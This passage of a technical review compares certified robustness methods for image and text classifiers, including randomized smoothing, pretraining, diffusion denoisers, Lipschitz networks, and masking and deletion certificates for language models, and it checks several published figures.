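With the noise fixed at $\sigma = 0.5$, the gain also shrinks as the radius grows, from 13 points at radius 0.25 to 4 points at radius 1.0, where certified accuracy rises from 20.8% to 25.2%. But the relative gain is fairly steady, between 21% and 27% of the original accuracy. I therefore think much of the gain's apparent decline with radius is due to increasing noise.

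The gains from pretraining and adversarial training seem to largely overlap at small radii when these results are compared with those for SmoothAdv. At radius 0.25, pretraining alone adds about 19 points over noise-matched training, SmoothAdv alone adds 12, and the two together add 19. At radius 1.0 the gains are 4, 16 and 16, so nearly all the improvement comes from adversarial training. This comparison is only a partial check because it combines two papers and two architectures. Qiu and colleagues also report 72.6% elsewhere, instead of 78.6%, for what looks like the same recipe. The difference is unexplained, and the lower figure would cut the gain from pretraining alone at radius 0.25 to 13 points.

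### Does the pretraining have to include noise?

Qiu and colleagues also varied what the network saw at each stage. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10, and in others they froze everything except the final layer. These are the certified accuracies at radius 0.25, in per cent:

| Pretraining images | Fine-tuning images | Whole network trained | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
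| clean | clean | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| clean | noisy, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 69.4 | 16.5 |
| noisy, $\sigma = 0.25$ | clean | 21.6 | 65.9 |
| noisy, $\sigma = 0.25$ | noisy, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| clean and noisy mixed | clean | 71.4 | 67.3 |

A network pretrained on clean ImageNet pictures still needs training on noisy ones. Training only a new final layer on noisy pictures gives a certified accuracy of just 16.5%. When the whole network is trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, it reaches 69.4%, about ten points more than a network trained from scratch. Adding noise during pretraining gains only another three points. So most of the benefit in this comparison seems to come from what the network learns about objects in general from ImageNet, and it can learn to handle noise later.

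Pretraining on noisy images and then fine-tuning the whole network on clean ones gives a certified accuracy of only 21.6%, because the network adapts to clean images and loses its tolerance for noise. Freezing the earlier layers during fine-tuning preserves most of that tolerance and gives a certified accuracy of 65.9%, but accuracy on clean images falls from 94.4% to 84.8%.

Pretraining on a mix of clean images and images with several noise levels avoids this trade-off. Qiu and colleagues suggest that clean CIFAR-10 images then resemble the pretraining data, so fine-tuning needs to change the network less. Even a single pass through the clean CIFAR-10 data was enough to reach 65.9%.

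Certified accuracy depended heavily on the type of normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalization does this with averages over a whole batch of images, so the averages change when the batches go from mixed-noise to clean images, and the network has to readjust. Layer normalization uses only values from the image being processed. With clean fine-tuning after mixed-noise pretraining, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 71.4% with layer normalization and 12.3% with batch normalization.

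The best model in the paper certifies 80.1%, 62.5%, 45.1% and 31.6% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. It had mixed-noise pretraining and no adversarial training, though Qiu and colleagues don't specify how they fine-tuned it. It matches SmoothAdv with pretraining at the two smaller radii (80% and 62%) and is six or seven points behind at the two larger ones. All four of its figures come from one network, whereas the SmoothAdv figures come from several. Qiu and colleagues describe the result at 0.25 as a 5.2-point improvement over the previous best method, but they compare it with a SmoothAdv figure of 74.9% rather than the 80% that Salman and colleagues had already obtained with pretraining.

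The smoothed version of the same network classifies 90.2% of clean images correctly. The 98.0% that Qiu and colleagues emphasize is the base classifier's accuracy.

Results on other datasets suggest that radius 1.0 is not a general limit. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned their mixed-noise network on clean pictures from four smaller datasets and compared it with networks that had ordinary ImageNet pretraining and noisy fine-tuning. On photographs of pets, their network certified 57.1% at radius 1.0, while the best rival certified 35.1%, a lead almost as large as at radius 0.25. On pictures of food, it led by about 12 points at both radii. At radius 1.0, however, it led by less than two points on textures and was slightly behind on flowers. These comparisons show that the radius at which a better pretrained network stops helping depends on the pictures. They don't measure the full value of pretraining,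 because they test mixed-noise pretraining against clean pretraining.

### Pretrained denoisers

Pretraining can also help by removing the noise before the classifier sees the image. *Denoised Smoothing*, a 2020 paper led by Salman, put a trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The radius formula still applies, because the two networks together count as the base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with an existing diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by predicting the noise in noisy pictures. (For text, a language model can do a similar job.)

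A diffusion model trains on pictures of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is a clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ gives the clean picture plus noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)/\bar{\alpha}_t}$. That is exactly the kind of picture randomized smoothing produces. One therefore picks the step at which this standard deviation equals $\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, it is the step where $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.8$. One then multiplies the noisy picture by $\sqrt{0.8}$, asks the model for its noise estimate $\hat{\varepsilon}$, and subtracts:

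$$\hat{x} = (x + \sigma\varepsilon) - \sigma\hat{\varepsilon} = x + \sigma(\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}).$$

Image generation normally takes many denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues use only one, because certification requires denoising thousands of copies of every image and because errors build up over repeated steps.

The formula also shows that the denoised picture differs from the original by $\sigma$ times the error in the noise estimate. The method's weakness is that the classifier therefore receives pictures unlike those it trained on, especially at high noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured the distance between the original and denoised versions of 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that it grew steadily with $\sigma$. Carlini and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem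 by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures.

Hedayatnia and colleagues add an adversarial search to that fine-tuning. They draw random noise, change it by a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss on the denoised picture, and train the classifier on the result. SmoothAdv looks for a bad picture, whereas this method looks for bad noise, meaning noise that the denoiser removes in a misleading way. The CIFAR-10 results below all use a ResNet-110 as the classifier (certified accuracy in per cent):

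| Training | radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv with pretraining (2019) | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 |
| Denoiser, ordinary classifier | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised pictures | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Denoiser, adversarial fine-tuning | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

With an ordinary classifier, the denoiser does about as well as plain noise-matched training. Fine-tuning helps a lot, especially at radius 1.0, where certified accuracy nearly doubles and passes the 38% that SmoothAdv reached with pretraining. At radius 0.25, the best denoiser result is still ten points behind SmoothAdv with pretraining. The denoiser figures come from only 500 test images, so each has a sampling error of about two points, but the lead at radius 1.0 is much larger than that.

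On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a pretrained classifier of 87 million. The SmoothAdv row gives the 2019 results for a ResNet-50, a much smaller network (certified accuracy in per cent):

| Training | radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 26 | 20 |
| Denoiser, ordinary classifier | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
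| Denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised pictures | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Denoiser, adversarial fine-tuning | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

Here the two pretrained networks beat SmoothAdv at small radii without further training. Their lead shrinks from nine points at radius 1.0 to two at 2.0, and by 2.5 they are behind. The pattern resembles the one on CIFAR-10 but occurs at larger radii. After the classifier is trained further on denoised images, the two networks together beat SmoothAdv at every radius, though barely at 3.0.

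Adversarial fine-tuning was better than ordinary fine-tuning at every ImageNet radius, usually by five to seven points. This is relevant to the question the 2019 experiment left open, because both versions start from the same pretrained parts and differ only in the use of adversarial search. However, the evidence is thin because the ImageNet figures come from 100 test images. Each figure has a sampling error of up to five points, and the results at the six radii aren't independent because they use the same images.

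Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best published $\ell_2$ results for their method, although on CIFAR-10 the claim applies only to radii 0.75 and 1.0. Other recent smoothing work also relies on pretrained denoisers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025, not the similarly named 2024 paper) uses them to build its base classifiers, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the idea to many denoising steps. The latter paper acknowledges that smoothing can still certify robustness only to small attacks and that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

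### Lipschitz networks and generated images

The main alternative to smoothing is currently to limit how fast a network's output can change. A function is 1-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $d$. Suppose a two-class network with this property labels a picture "cat" when its output is positive and "dog" when it is negative. If the output for a picture is 0.6, no change to the picture with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.6 can change the label to "dog". Computing this certificate takes a single run of the network, and the certificate holds with certainty.

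It is hard to build such a network without making it too weak to classify well. Multiplying the bounds of the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but it is usually far too loose. It can be tight if the layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. *LipNeXt* introduces a way to keep matrices orthogonal during training that takes little compute. This made it possible to train networks with one or two billion parameters, where most earlier ones had at most 32 million.

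Its CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on extra data. The usual radii in this line of work are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), all of which are small. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the network with 256 million parameters certified 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3% of test images at these radii. With additional images generated by a diffusion model, it certified 79.2%, 68.0% and 54.9%. The gain grows with the radius, from 6 points to almost 12, unlike the gain from pretraining in the SmoothAdv experiments. On CIFAR-100 the gain shrinks slightly, from about 7 points to 5, so there may be no general rule.

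The generated pictures seem to help by preventing overfitting. Without them, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on clean images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With them, doubling the size again improved both, to 92.7% and 55.8%. *LipNeXt* presents these as the best results for deterministic $\ell_2$ certificates. The certified accuracy is still well below the 68.2% that the best model of Salman and colleagues reached in 2019, using smoothing and extra data, at the slightly larger radius of 0.435. Part of that gap arises because deterministic certificates are certain, while smoothing certificates hold only with high probability.

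On ImageNet, the largest *LipNeXt* models used neither pretraining nor generated images. The two-billion-parameter version certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255, slightly more than the 40.7% of an earlier 86-million-parameter network, which had gained about three points from training on generated images. At radius 1.0, a separately trained *LipNeXt* model certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network and 45% for SmoothAdv in 2019. Nobody has yet reported whether pretraining on a much larger dataset would narrow the gap between *LipNeXt* and SmoothAdv, and *LipNeXt* leaves training on image–text pairs to future work.

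## How can a bound be certified for text?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so one can't add Gaussian noise to them as one can to pixel values. Texts also vary in length, and the $\ell_2$ norm can only compare inputs of the same size. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) cites both problems as reasons to smooth text in some other way.

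One workaround is to add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into. The usual formula then gives a certified radius in embedding space, but the certificate covers a text edit only if the edit moves the embeddings by less than this radius. Suppose the embeddings of any two different words are a distance of 1 apart. Replacing one word then moves the text by 1, and replacing four moves it by 2. Inserting a single word at the start of a 100-word text moves it by about 10, because every other word shifts along one place and almost every position now holds a different word.

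Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with this shift with Text-CRS, a framework that sets one limit on changes to the embeddings and another on the total number of places that words move. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) worked out what these limits imply for ordinary edits. Deleting the first word of a 100-word text moves the other 99 words by one place each. Text-CRS also treats the deleted word as moving 99 places to the end, for a total of 198. The most it can certify for a text of that length is 100, even if every random copy gets the same answer. By the same calculation, it cannot guarantee robustness to one arbitrary deletion in any text longer than two words. Its certificates are valid in embedding space and cover some edits, such as deletions near the end, but they don't translate into a number of words that an attacker may edit.

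### What may the attacker change?

Most text certificates therefore count edits directly. They differ in their threat model, which specifies the edits an attacker may make. Four are common:

- With synonym substitution, the attacker can turn "a great film" into "a terrific film" if a fixed table lists "terrific" as a synonym of "great".
- With replacement of any $r$ words, the attacker can turn "a great film" into "a gr8 film" or "a purple film" by changing one word.
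- With edit distance, the attacker can also turn "a great film" into "not a great film", which takes one insertion.
- With an added suffix, the attacker leaves a harmful request unchanged and puts a string of nonsense words after it.

The synonym model usually lets the attacker replace every word at once, which makes sense only because the synonym table limits the replacements. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender can't know which table an attacker will use. Some attacks use up to 50 synonyms for a word, and others misspell words or ask a language model for replacements. A certificate for any $r$ replacements covers all of these attacks if they change at most $r$ words. It doesn't cover even one inserted word, so Huang and colleagues turned to edit distance. A certificate for $r$ edits also covers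 an added suffix of up to $r$ words.

Even a small radius covers a great many texts. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 1.8 trillion ways to replace two words in a 38-word news item.

None of these threat models accounts for meaning. Changing "a great film" to "a terrible film" takes one edit, and a good classifier should change its answer, so a certificate that the answer survives any one-word change would be a fault. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single adjective can decide the sentiment of a text, whereas tasks such as detecting fake news usually depend on the whole text. Large certified radii are therefore more desirable for detecting fake news than for classifying sentiment.

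### Certificates without random sampling

Jia and colleagues (2019) and another group that year adapted interval bound propagation to synonym substitution. For each word, the method takes the embeddings of the word and all its synonyms and finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. It then passes these ranges through the network, just as the original method does with ranges of pixel values. A single calculation covers all of the roughly $10^{70}$ versions of a 100-word review with five options per word.

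The weakness is that the ranges include many points that correspond to no word. Suppose the embeddings of "good", "great" and "fine" are (0.9, 0.2), (1.0, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.4), and the network adds the two coordinates. All three words give 1.1, but interval arithmetic allows any sum from 0.8 to 1.4, because the first coordinate ranges from 0.7 to 1.0 and the second from 0.1 to 0.4. As with images, such errors grow from layer to layer. Zeng and colleagues say this makes the method hard to scale to large networks such as BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

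BERT also splits words into pieces. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) points out that the interval methods work on whole-word embeddings, so they don't apply to models that read characters or word pieces. If a synonym has more pieces than the original word, there is no longer one range for each position.

A Lipschitz bound can use edit distance instead. Suppose one edit changes the network's margin, the winning class's score minus the runner-up's, by at most 0.4. A text with a margin of 0.9 then keeps its label after any two edits, because the margin is still at least 0.1. Convolutional networks suit this approach because they process text in short windows. An edit affects only the windows that contain it, and if the network adds up the results from all the windows, shifting the rest of the text doesn't change its contribution to the sum.

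Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2024) built certificates of this kind for convolutional text classifiers. These certificates need no random copies, but they don't apply to transformers, the architecture of BERT and nearly all current language models. Huang and colleagues report that these certificates also have accuracy and certified radii well below those of randomized smoothing.

### Random masking and its ceiling

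Random masking applies to any architecture and needs no synonym table. RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, makes many copies of an $N$-word text. In each copy, it keeps $k$ randomly chosen words and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. The base classifier then votes on each copy, as with images, and $p_A$ is again the winning answer's share of the votes.

Suppose an attacker now changes $r$ of the words. If a copy hides all of them, it is identical to the copy that the original text would have produced, and its label can't change. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose which words to keep, and $\binom{N-r}{k}$ of them avoid every changed word. The share of copies on which the attack has no effect is therefore

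$$\rho = \frac{\binom{N-r}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The remaining share, $1-\rho$, contains at least one changed word, and the original vote says nothing about how the classifier will label those copies. In the worst case, all of them used to get the winning answer and none does any longer. The winning answer then keeps a share of $p_A - (1-\rho)$. It is certain to win if that is more than one half, which gives the condition

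$$p_A > 1.5 - \rho.$$

With two classes, this is also the best one can do from $p_A$ alone. For a 100-word text with ten words kept, the condition becomes:

| Words changed, $r$ | $\rho$ | $p_A$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.773 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.848 |
| 5 | 0.584 | 0.916 |
| 6 | 0.522 | 0.978 |
| 7 | 0.467 | 1.033 |

A $p_A$ of 0.80 certifies three words, 0.95 certifies five, and 0.98 certifies six. Certifying seven would require a probability above 1, so no classifier can do it, however well trained.

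RanMASK uses a slightly more generous rule, which multiplies the possible loss $1-\rho$ by a factor $\beta$, the probability that a copy gets the winning answer given that it contains a changed word. This is correct if $\beta$ refers to the words the attacker actually changes. But Zeng and colleagues estimate $\beta$ by averaging over randomly chosen words, find that it is almost equal to $p_A$, and use $p_A$ in its place. With $p_A = 0.80$, their rule certifies four words instead of three.

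But an attacker won't choose words at random. Suppose at least one of the four most important words appears in 35% of the copies, and all of those copies get the winning answer. Changing these words could flip all 35%, which would cut the winning share from 80% to 45% and make the four-word certificate false. Setting $\beta = 1$ removes the problem and gives the rule in the table. The ceiling is the same under both rules, because at $p_A = 1$ each requires $\rho$ to exceed one half.

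The largest bound a Gaussian certificate can give is limited only by the number of samples. Masking has a limit that more samples can't raise, because copies that leave a changed word unmasked may be unlike any copy of the original text.

The only way to raise the ceiling is to hide more words. For a 100-word text, the largest possible radius depends on the number of words kept as follows:

| Words kept, $k$ | Largest certifiable $r$ |
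|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 1 | 49 |

The last row has no practical use because certifying 49 changes would require the classifier to give the same answer for more than 99% of the words when it sees them one at a time. Hiding more words raises the maximum number of changes that can be certified but usually lowers $p_A$.

Better training can therefore improve a masking certificate in two ways. At a fixed masking rate, it raises $p_A$ and moves the model towards the ceiling. It may also keep $p_A$ high when fewer words are left, which allows a higher masking rate and so raises the ceiling. Because the radius is a whole number, a small increase in $p_A$ may not change it. In the ten-word example, the radius stays at four when $p_A$ rises from 0.85 to 0.91, and at six when $p_A$ rises from 0.98 to 1.

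### Other random changes, same rule

The masking argument requires only a lower bound $\rho$ on the share of random copies that the attack leaves unaffected, so it also works for random synonyms and random deletions.

SAFER replaces every word in a copy with a random word from a set of up to 100 similar ones. Suppose the attacker changes "great" to "terrific", and the sets for these two words share 90 of their 100 members. Then 90% of the random choices are equally likely before and after the attack, and at most 10% of the votes can change. If the attacker replaces several words, $\rho$ is the product of their overlaps, using the synonym with the smallest overlap for each word. The condition for two classes is again $p_A > 1.5 - \rho$. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone.

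SAFER can certify some texts in which every word may change, even though ten words with an overlap of 0.9 each would reduce $\rho$ to 0.35, well below one half. It follows chains of synonyms, from a word to its synonyms, to their synonyms, and so on. If a chain contains no more than 100 words, they all share one set, so their overlap is exactly 1 and swapping one for another has no effect on the random copies. Only words in longer chains reduce $\rho$. However, the guarantee depends on the table and does not cover an attacker who uses a word outside it.

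Random deletion handles insertions as well. CERT-ED deletes each word independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and closes the gaps. Masking can't handle insertions because it preserves the length of the text, so a copy of a 101-word text never matches a copy of a 100-word text. With deletion, the two texts produce the same copies whenever the extra word is deleted.

A substitution both removes a word and adds one, which makes it the most damaging kind of edit. After $r$ substitutions, a share $\rho = p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the copies contains none of the changed words. With $p_B$ for the runner-up's share, the certified edit distance is

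$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} \frac{2 + p_B - p_A}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With two classes, this is the masking rule again, apart from the borderline case in which the two sides are equal. Even with perfect agreement, the radius can't exceed 3 at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%.

These ceilings are low compared with a typical suffix attack. If an attacker adds 20 words to a prompt and the procedure deletes 90% of all words, only 12% of the copies contain none of the added words, so no certificate computed on the original prompt can cover this attack.

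A certificate computed on the prompt that arrives can do better if we assume the attacker only inserts words. Suppose a detector labels prompts as harmful or harmless, and would have labelled the original prompt harmful because at least half of its copies get that label. Since 12% of the copies of the altered prompt contain only original words, at least 6% of the altered prompt's copies get the harmful label too. So if more than 94% come out as harmless, the detector would have labelled the original prompt harmless. Huang and colleagues give the general formula for this case, which for two classes is $r = \lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} 2(1-p_A) \rfloor$. The radius $r$ has no ceiling except the one due to sampling. The suffix can still change the answer, but the changed answer can't have a very large majority.

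### How large are the certified edit distances?

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They fine-tuned it on texts with the same random deletions that certification uses, which is the text version of noise-matched training. They then used 4,000 copies of each text to compute a certificate with 95% confidence. The five tasks were sorting news by topic (AG News), judging film reviews (IMDB), detecting spam (SpamAssassin), and recognizing unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). Each entry gives accuracy on unaltered texts in per cent, followed by the median certified edit distance in words:

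| Dataset (average words) | No smoothing | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (38) | 94.8 | 93.3 / 2 | 91.7 / 3 | 87.8 / 3 | 25.1 / 0 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5 | 89.6 / 1 | 88.3 / 2 | 85.6 / 3 | 68.0 / 6 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0 | 97.8 / 3 | 97.8 / 6 | 97.8 / 10 | 84.2 / 25 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2 | 98.9 / 3 | 98.3 / 6 | 96.1 / 10 | 86.9 / 19 |
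| SatNews (385) | 94.2 | 95.6 / 2 | 93.2 / 5 | 92.1 / 8 | 85.8 / 16 |
| Ceiling | | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |

Long texts can lose most of their words with little loss of accuracy. At a deletion rate of 95%, a typical email in the spam dataset keeps about 11 words, yet accuracy stays within a quarter of a point of the unsmoothed model's. AG News items are much shorter, so at a deletion rate of 99% most copies are empty, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing among four topics.

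On SpamAssassin and LUN, the median reaches the ceiling at deletion rates of 80% and 90%, so no training method could raise it further at those rates. But raising the deletion rate from 90% to 95% increases the median from six edits to ten, without reducing accuracy on SpamAssassin.

Better training has far more room to raise the bound on IMDB. At a deletion rate of 90%, the median review is certified against two edits, which puts its $p_A$ between about 0.69 and 0.77. If all the votes agreed, the bound would be six edits. It is uncertain how much of that gap training could close, because the opinion in a review may depend on a few words that are deleted from most copies.

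Huang and colleagues also ran RanMASK with the same base model. On the four datasets with longer texts, CERT-ED was more accurate and its certificates covered more texts. Results on AG News were mixed. CERT-ED was about three times as fast because it passes shorter texts to the model. Certifying one text took between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

A fixed deletion rate doesn't suit texts of very different lengths. At 90%, a 400-word article keeps about 40 words, while a 30-word message keeps three. AdaptDel, from the same research group, makes the rate depend on the length $|x|$ of the text:

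$$p_{\text{del}}(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right).$$

When the deletion rate depends on text length, long texts keep about $k$ words each, and short texts use the minimum deletion rate $p_{\min}$. For SpamAssassin with a minimum of 90%, $k$ is 23. A 1,000-word email therefore loses 97.7% of its words, which raises the maximum number of substitutions that can be certified from 6 to 29.

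The proof becomes harder because an insertion or deletion changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate. The same shortened copy can then be more likely to come from one text than from the other. AdaptDel bounds the worst case for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to $r$ edits. This adds little to the running time because the bounds depend only on the vote shares and the numbers of edits, so AdaptDel doesn't need to classify new copies.

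A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and uses the training data to find how many words to keep in each group. The following results use the whole test set except on Yelp, a set of customer reviews with five possible ratings, for which Huang and colleagues sampled 10,000 reviews. Each entry gives accuracy in per cent and the mean certified edit distance, with wrong answers counted as zero:

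| Dataset | No smoothing | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, minimum 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3 | 58.6 / 0.75 | 57.0 / 0.99 | 56.2 / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5 | 88.3 / 2.35 | 88.0 / 2.86 | 88.1 / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0 | 97.8 / 5.03 | 97.7 / 6.25 | 96.9 / 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2 | 98.2 / 4.94 | 97.9 / 5.65 | 95.1 / 10.69 |

AdaptDel enlarges the average certificate by 14% to 32% and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the average certificate on SpamAssassin and LUN but has little effect on Yelp, where the average is still less than one edit.

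Huang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that the median certificate covers, compared with CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%. Each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five edits. Against CERT-ED at 95%, the advantage of AdaptDel+ on SpamAssassin and LUN shrinks to between five and six orders of magnitude, which is less than one extra edit, and its accuracy is about one point lower. Much of the apparent gain comes from deleting more words, which CERT-ED can do too. The benefit of adapting the rate is clearest for texts much longer than average, and a median can hide it.

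## Do pretrained language models have higher certified bounds?

Pretrained language models probably have higher certified bounds than smaller networks trained from scratch, but the main experiments don't isolate the effect of pretraining. CERT-ED and AdaptDel both start from RoBERTa, so their results don't include a model without pretraining. The cleanest test would be to train the same transformer twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and certify both the same way. SAFER, RanMASK and Text-CRS, three of the best-known smoothing methods for text, don't include that test either.

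A model can have higher certified accuracy for two reasons. It may classify more texts correctly, which tends to raise its certified accuracy at every radius. Its votes may also be more consistent, so that fewer texts lose their certification as the radius grows. Only the second reason shows that the model's correct answers are harder to change.

### BERT and smaller networks

The most direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues (2020), who tested three networks on IMDB film reviews using SAFER, which classifies a review by majority vote over copies with random synonym substitutions. The attacker could replace every word at once with a synonym from a table. Certified accuracy was 81.16% for a word-level convolutional network, 82.03% for a character-level one, and 87.35% for BERT. The same requirement applied to all three networks, because the share of votes an attacker can change depends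 on the review and the synonym sets, not on the network.

BERT's six-point lead seems to come about equally from accuracy and consistency. With smoothing, the word network classified 88.09% of unaltered reviews correctly, so about 7% of all reviews were classified correctly but not certified. BERT without smoothing classified 91% correctly. If smoothing didn't raise that figure, at most 4% of reviews were classified correctly but not certified. Higher accuracy would then account for about three points of the lead, and more consistent votes for the other three. Smoothing usually lowers accuracy a little, in which case consistency accounts for more of the lead.

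The choice of noise made a bigger difference than the choice of network. SAFER draws its random synonyms from sets of limited size, and Ye and colleagues varied that limit for the word network (per cent):

| Largest synonym set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

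Increasing the number of synonyms from 20 to 100 added almost 16 points with the same network. With 1,000 synonyms, nearly every correct answer had a certificate, but the network got many more reviews wrong. A model that handles odd substitutions better could perhaps benefit from larger synonym sets, just as SmoothAdv networks could use a different noise level from noise-matched networks.

Pretraining alone did not make BERT robust. When Ye and colleagues attacked the ordinary model by substituting words, its accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. The 87.35% figure is for BERT with smoothing and training on random synonyms.

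BERT also differs from the convolutional networks in architecture and size, and it splits words into pieces. But Ye and colleagues trained only BERT's top layer on the reviews, so most of what made the votes consistent must already have been in the pretrained layers. This favours pretraining as the explanation. We can't tell from this experiment how much the transformer architecture contributed, because a convolutional network with similar pretraining might have done just as well.

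Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, tested BERT alongside an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. They used a different kind of noise for each kind of edit:

- For synonym substitution, they add noise that makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones.
- For reordering, they shuffle the words at random.
- For insertion, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings.
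- For deletion, they set the embeddings of randomly chosen words to zero.

They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five attacks on news items, product reviews and film reviews. We can't tell from this average what BERT contributes.

Even separate scores for each model would have to be compared carefully, because some of the radii are distances between embeddings. Suppose replacing a typical word moves a text by 1 in one model's embeddings and by 5 in another's. A radius of 2 then covers several replacements in the first model and none in the second, so the same radius doesn't certify the same amount of change to the text. Radii for deletion count words, so they don't have this problem.

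Text-CRS also has three training aids. Equal Gaussian noise in every direction can distort the embeddings, so one aid learns how much noise to add in each direction to enlarge the certified radius. Part of any improvement over earlier methods may therefore come from this change to the noise, regardless of which model is used.

The smaller networks in such comparisons often have some pretraining too. The Text-CRS paper notes that it is common practice to take word embeddings from a source such as GloVe, which derives them from a large collection of text, and to keep them frozen while the rest of the network trains. In that case, the comparison is between a network that starts with pretrained word embeddings and one in which every layer is pretrained.

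Word embeddings alone can change a deterministic bound, because interval bounds are tighter when a word's synonyms have similar embeddings. In the earlier example, the ranges for "good", "great" and "fine" allowed any coordinate sum from 0.8 to 1.4. If training moved them to (0.90, 0.20), (0.92, 0.20) and (0.88, 0.22), the range would shrink to between 1.08 and 1.14. In 2023, another group, led by Wang, trained "robustness-aware" embeddings by pulling synonyms together and keeping other words apart. This is a very small form of pretraining, and it needs a synonym table, but it shows that training before the main task can tighten a deterministic bound as well as improve a vote.

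### How well does RoBERTa classify masked text?

A masking certificate depends on how often a model gives the right answer when most words are missing. Zeng and colleagues measured this for RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on masked texts. They used AG News and SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. For each of 1,000 test texts, they classified 5,000 masked copies and computed a certificate with 95% confidence.

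The next table gives some of their results. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the largest number of changed words that their rule could certify in a 43-word news item or a 19-word film sentence if every vote agreed.

| Dataset | Words masked | Accuracy (%) | Reported median certificate (words) | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 0 |
| AG News | 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 1 |
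| AG News | 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 2 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 6 |
| AG News | 95% | 85.8 | 5 | 12 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4 | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 70% | 83.3 | 2 | 1 |
| SST-2 | 80% | 81.4 | 2 | 2 |
| SST-2 | 90% | 49.6 | none | 5 |

Several of the reported medians are larger than the rule allows. With 40% of words masked, for example, a word the attacker has changed is still visible in 60% of the copies, so the remaining 40% can't guarantee a majority. All the reported medians are probably one word too high, because the published procedure raises the number of changed words until the condition fails and then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. Subtracting one makes every entry in the table possible and reduces the paper's best results from five words to four on AG News and from two to one on SST-2.

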